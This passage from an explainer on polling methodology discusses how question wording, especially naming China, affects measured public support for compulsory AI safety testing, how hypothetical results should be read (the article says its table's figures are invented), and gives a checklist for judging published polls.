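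Afterwards, the pollster should publish every version of the survey with its results, including those that showed no effect, along with the question order and the anonymized individual answers. Other researchers could then check whether another reasonable analysis changes the conclusion.

Measuring change over time requires repeating the same wording. Change Research named different costs in its 2025 and 2026 questions, so Swartz's comparison can't separate a change in opinion from a change in the question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 people the same core questions on AI in the spring and again in the summer. Two surveys of that size can reliably detect changes of about 5.4 points before weighting. Repeating all eight versions would be even more informative, because a fall in support for testing in every version would suggest a general change of opinion, while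 a fall only in the versions that name China would suggest that people had become more worried about China.

Asking identical questions before and after an event doesn't show what caused a change in the answers. Bertoli, Jakli and Pascoe (2026) analyse the biases in such comparisons, including those that use panels or quotas. If support for testing rises after an AI accident, the cause might be the accident, other news that month or a change in who answered.

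### What would each result mean?

The percentages in this table are also invented.

| Result | Support for compulsory tests without China | With China | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shifts, majority stays | 70% | 62% | Most people want tests even with China in mind |
| Majority reverses | 56% | 42%, with 51% for companies' own tests | Neither version alone describes public opinion |
| Only one party moves | Republicans 64%, Democrats 76% | Republicans 48%, Democrats 75% | The overall figure hides a partisan reaction |
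| No clear change | 70% | 69% | Naming China probably lowers support by less than 5 points |

If support for testing shifts with the question's wording but remains a majority, advocates could fairly claim public support, as long as they didn't quote 70% as if it were independent of the wording. Opponents could fairly reply that concern about China makes some people hesitate.

A reversal would be harder to interpret. It wouldn't show that people are confused, since rivalry with China is a relevant reason to oppose a delay. The version that names China wouldn't be the true measure of opinion either, because it still leaves out other considerations. A poll can't settle whether testing helps China, so politicians would have to argue about that. The question about who is ahead would help explain the reversal. If support fell mainly among people who think America leads, they may fear losing that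 lead.

Naming China could plausibly change answers in only one party, since Pew Research Center found that Republicans care more than Democrats about leading in AI. Data Colada warns against concluding that two groups differ because an effect is statistically significant in one and not in the other. Suppose that naming China lowers support by 6 points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats in a survey of 3,140 people. Only the Republican change is statistically significant, but chance could easily produce a gap of up to 7 points between the parties, and this gap is only 3. The 15-point difference in the table would be easy to detect, even with about 1,400 people before weighting.

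### Objections

Incentives for a probability panel of 3,760 people would cost between about $19,000 and $75,000 at Pew's rates of $5 to $20 a person, plus recruitment and staff costs. But an organisation that already runs large surveys could add the question to one of them. Pew's June survey was large enough to detect an effect of about 5.2 points after weighting.

Asking people's opinions both before and after they see the experimental wording is cheaper, because fewer respondents are needed for the same precision. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* reports new tests of this method on both probability and opt-in samples, but describes best practice as still underdeveloped. Respondents might also guess why a question is repeated, as they may have in the New Majority survey.

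A more serious objection is that the choice is artificial. A government could require tests and also spend more on research, so it might not lose ground to China. The design partly addresses this by asking people to choose between two policies that Congress could adopt, rather than between "safety" and "speed". It still can't show how people would choose among full programmes, and a conjoint experiment like the seven-country one is better suited to that. It also can't show how long a delay people would accept, which a later survey could test by varying the delay at random from a month to five years.

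No wording is neutral, which is a good reason to distrust any single percentage. But the experiment measures the difference between wordings, which doesn't require either to be neutral. Choosing the pool of 30 questions does involve judgment, so the pollster should publish the pool and let critics recalculate the average without the questions they dislike.

### A checklist for reading a published poll

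- **Exact question.** Find the wording and all the answer options. If the sponsor hasn't published them, give the headline little weight.
- **Alternative.** Check what people were choosing against. A rule that beats "no regulation" might lose to a milder rule.
- **Costs.** See whether both options have a drawback, and whether ordinary people would mind the two about equally.
- **China.** Notice whether the question names a rival, predicts that it will win or assumes that the United States is ahead.
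- **Earlier questions.** Read what respondents saw first, especially arguments or descriptions of disasters.
- **Unsure respondents.** Look for a "not sure" option, and check whether the headline leaves those people out.
- **Sample.** Check who answered, when, and whether they were volunteers. For a party or age group, look for its own margin of error.
- **Sponsor and headline.** Find out who paid, then check whether respondents really had to choose between the things that the headline compares, which is unclear for the survey that Jones reported.
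- **Change over time.** Trust a trend only if the wording, answer options and type of sample stayed the same.
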